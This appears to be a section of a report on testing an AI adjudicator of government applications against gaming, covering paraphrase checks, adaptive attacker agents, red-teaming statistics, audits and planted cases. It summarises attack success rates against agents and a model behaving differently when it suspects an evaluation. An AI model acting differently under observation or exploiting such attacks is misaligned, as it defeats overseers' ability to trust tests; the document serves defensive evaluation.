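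An office also shouldn't tune its system to one check. When Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong contradictions between the two fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong disagreements between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. The rise is only five questions out of 104 and could be chance, but the result gives no reason to expect an improvement on one check to carry over to another.

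### Rewording without changing the facts

A flip counts as a failure only if the rewording preserved the facts, and language models often change more than a tester wants. In their single-message tests, Yao and colleagues required each note containing an invented fact to add exactly one relevant claim and no argument or emotion. Even after up to two rewrites, only 71% of the notes passed a check by another model. To check rewordings, the office can reuse the fact comparison described earlier and have people read a sample.

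As in the experiment proposed for close calls, the office also needs unchanged copies. If the adjudicator approves a request 40% of the time, two identical copies get different decisions 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of the time. The effect of rewording is the difference:

S(reworded) − S(identical)

An applicant can exploit random variation in decisions as easily as sensitivity to wording, but the two need different fixes. Using a set of forecasting questions, Fluri and colleagues asked each question four times in identical words and found that chance explained less than a fifth of the strong disagreements between forecasts for paraphrased questions.

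Testing with random paraphrases can make a model look more robust than it is. Fluri and colleagues also tested a smaller model that predicts whether a case involves a human rights violation. When they reworded a random fact, the model changed its prediction only in cases where it had been close to undecided. When they instead used the model's internals to find the fact it weighted most and reworded that one, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped. Applicants can't see inside the adjudicator, but with enough feedback they may discover which sentence matters.

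### An applicant that adapts

The closest stand-in for a determined applicant is an AI agent that is given the true facts, told to get an approval, and allowed to revise its application after each answer. It should see only the feedback that real applicants see, whether that is a bare refusal or a score. Running the test with each kind of feedback would show how much the score helps people game the office's rule.

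The office should set the number of attempts to test, for example 1, 3, 10 and 50, and a limit on the agent's spending before testing starts. Otherwise a tester can stop early and report a reassuring result, or continue until something breaks. Plotting W(k) for several numbers of attempts is more useful than reporting a single figure, because the curve shows roughly where a rate limit would have to be set.

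Attacks developed for a particular system can succeed far more often than existing ones. CAISI's strongest existing attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an 11% success rate. Testers from the agency and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model, using some of the tasks in a simulated workplace. When they tried these attacks on other tasks there, the success rate was 81%. A newer model may resist these attacks, but testing a defence only against old attacks reveals little about how well it would withstand an opponent who adapts. An office could also invite outsiders to attack a copy of its system. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes research based on a public contest of this kind.

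An office that worries about brokers can also use separate tasks for learning and testing. The agent practises on one set of applications, keeps notes, and then gets a single attempt at each application in a fresh set. If it does much better than an agent without notes, lessons from some clients help others, and a cap on each client's attempts won't be enough.

Testing on fresh cases also guards against luck. A tester who searches thousands of wordings will find some that passed by chance, and only a new trial shows which still work. Liu found the punctuation weakness by exploring, then confirmed it on 200 new questions after screening out any that overlapped with 91 earlier files of test material.

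### Honest applicants in the same test

Qualified applicants in the test should make the mistakes that real people make, such as typing half a metre instead of a metre and a half, forgetting an attachment, or describing the tool case in stiff English. Each applicant should get the same budget and feedback as the agent trying to cheat, since otherwise R(k) and W(k) are not comparable.

The most revealing test cases are twins, in which two owners make the same correction to the same drawing, one honestly and one not. The adjudicator can tell them apart only by requesting a surveyor's record. Unless it does, any change that raises R(k) for the honest owner raises W(k) for the liar equally. Requesting the record lets it improve one measure without worsening the other. Twins therefore show whether a better score comes from better checking or only from becoming stricter or more lenient.

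### What a clean result allows

The 2.7% limit given earlier for GPT-6.1-Sol is the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with no failures on 108 clear denials. To derive it, suppose the true rate is u. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − u)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For larger tests, 3/n is a good approximation. The next table applies the bound to a million unqualified applications, each with the same number of attempts as the test allowed.

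| Cases with no failures | Highest rate at 95% confidence | Wrongful approvals this allows per million |
|---|---|---|
| 108 | 2.7% | About 27,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 100 |

If only 100,000 of the million applications are unqualified, the numbers in the last column fall to a tenth. The true rate may be far lower than the bound, or even zero. But if an office can tolerate only a hundred wrongful approvals per million, a few hundred test cases aren't enough to show that it meets that limit.

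Retrying a case doesn't enlarge the sample the way a new case does. Anthropic tested Opus 5 with its strongest protections on 129 web-browsing scenarios, with ten attempts at each, and no attack succeeded. Because vulnerability varies so much between scenarios, it is safer to count each scenario as one trial, which gives an upper bound of 2.3% on the share of scenarios where an attack would succeed within ten attempts. Treating all 1,290 attempts as independent trials would give a bound of 0.23% per attempt.

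Cases can also be related to each other. The 108 clear denials came from at most ten written policies. If a model either understood a policy or failed on every case under it, the 108 cases would count as only ten independent ones, and the bound would rise from 2.7% to 26%. The right bound is probably much closer to 2.7%, because other models wrongly approved some cases under a policy and correctly denied others. An office can reduce this problem by covering many rules with a few cases each. It should also decide beforehand how to count missing answers. Liu calculated the result twice, counting every missing answer first as a success and then as a failure, which shows how much the missing answers could change it.

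A test can't measure robustness to attacks that nobody tried, however large the sample. The bound applies only to the kinds of application and applicant in the test, and both will change once people start using the system.

### Auditing approvals by attempt number

In live use the office doesn't know who qualifies, so it has to check a sample. It could randomly select approvals from those granted on the first attempt, the second, the third and so on, then verify the facts behind each. It should sample later approvals more heavily, as the earlier example of 1,000 people who try again after a refusal shows. There, 900 qualify and pass 80% of the time, while 100 don't qualify and pass 2% of the time.

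| Further attempt | Rightful approvals | Wrongful approvals | Wrongful share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 720 | 2.0 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 144 | 2.0 | 1.3% |
| 3 | 29 | 1.9 | 6.3% |
| 4 | 6 | 1.9 | 25% |

By the fourth attempt, a quarter of the approvals are wrongful, even though nobody has learned anything and each unqualified applicant's chance of approval has stayed at 2%. The share rises because most qualified people pass early and leave. An office that saw these audit results might wrongly conclude that applicants were getting better at gaming.

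To detect learning, the office has to divide wrongful approvals at each attempt by the number of unqualified people who made that attempt, which requires auditing some refusals as well. If the rate rises from 2% to 5% over successive attempts, applicants may be learning from the feedback, but those who keep applying may also have had stronger cases from the start. The audited refusals let the office estimate D, which it can't do from appeals alone because many people never appeal.

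### Edit sequences and clusters

Studying records of what changed between attempts costs less than carrying out audits. If an application passes after a refusal and no relevant fact has changed or been added, the adjudicator's two decisions are inconsistent. The office can count these reversals without visiting anyone, which gives it a version of S for the wordings applicants actually use. It can then audit a sample of the reversals to see whether the refusal or the approval was wrong.

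For sequences that look like a search, such as falling claims in a myTax log, the useful measure is how often audits find that each pattern ended in a wrongful approval. If 30% of stepwise reductions end that way, compared with 4% of single corrections, the pattern can guide later checks. But it wouldn't justify refusing anyone, since 70% of the people who reduced their claims step by step ended with a valid claim.

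A cluster of claims just under a hidden limit can reveal probing that doesn't show up as a series of claims from one applicant, such as when a broker spreads the probes across clients. If the office then moves the limit, the time until a new cluster forms roughly measures how quickly applicants find the new limit. A small office may have too few claims near any limit to see a cluster.

These records also include information people never meant to declare. Someone using a pre-check may enter a guess and then delete it, and would be less willing to enter one that could become evidence. EU data protection law requires an office to have a specified purpose for keeping personal data and to keep it no longer than necessary. American tax law restricts who may see returns, so outside testers may have to use invented returns or work under the agency's supervision. The office can reduce the intrusion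 by storing which facts changed instead of every draft, deleting the logs after a fixed period, and telling applicants what it records. It could also bar its measurement staff from passing individual drafts to investigators, but it would then have to accept leaving some of the cheating it notices unpunished.

### Planted applications

An office can plant invented applications among the real ones, knowing from the start which should pass. This measures W(k) and D for the whole system, including staff who overrule the software, and requires no home visits.

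Laboratory results may not hold in practice, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this shape a real choice, in 43% of audit transcripts. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour. The audits looked at general conduct, not permit decisions, but an adjudicator could also behave differently when it suspects a test, for example by being stricter when an application looks artificial. To check for this, an office could send the same cases through its laboratory test and its live queue and compare the results.

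Planted applications need legal authority, because a false statement to a government office is often an offence even when it is made only to test the system. The office also needs a reliable way to stop them before it pays out money or issues a permit. A fictional building on a real lot could alarm the neighbours if applications are public, and a fictional customs entry has no goods for an officer to inspect. The office also has to remove the planted cases from its records afterwards. Otherwise a system that learns from past returns or decisions might treat invented claims as normal and wrongly approve more of them.
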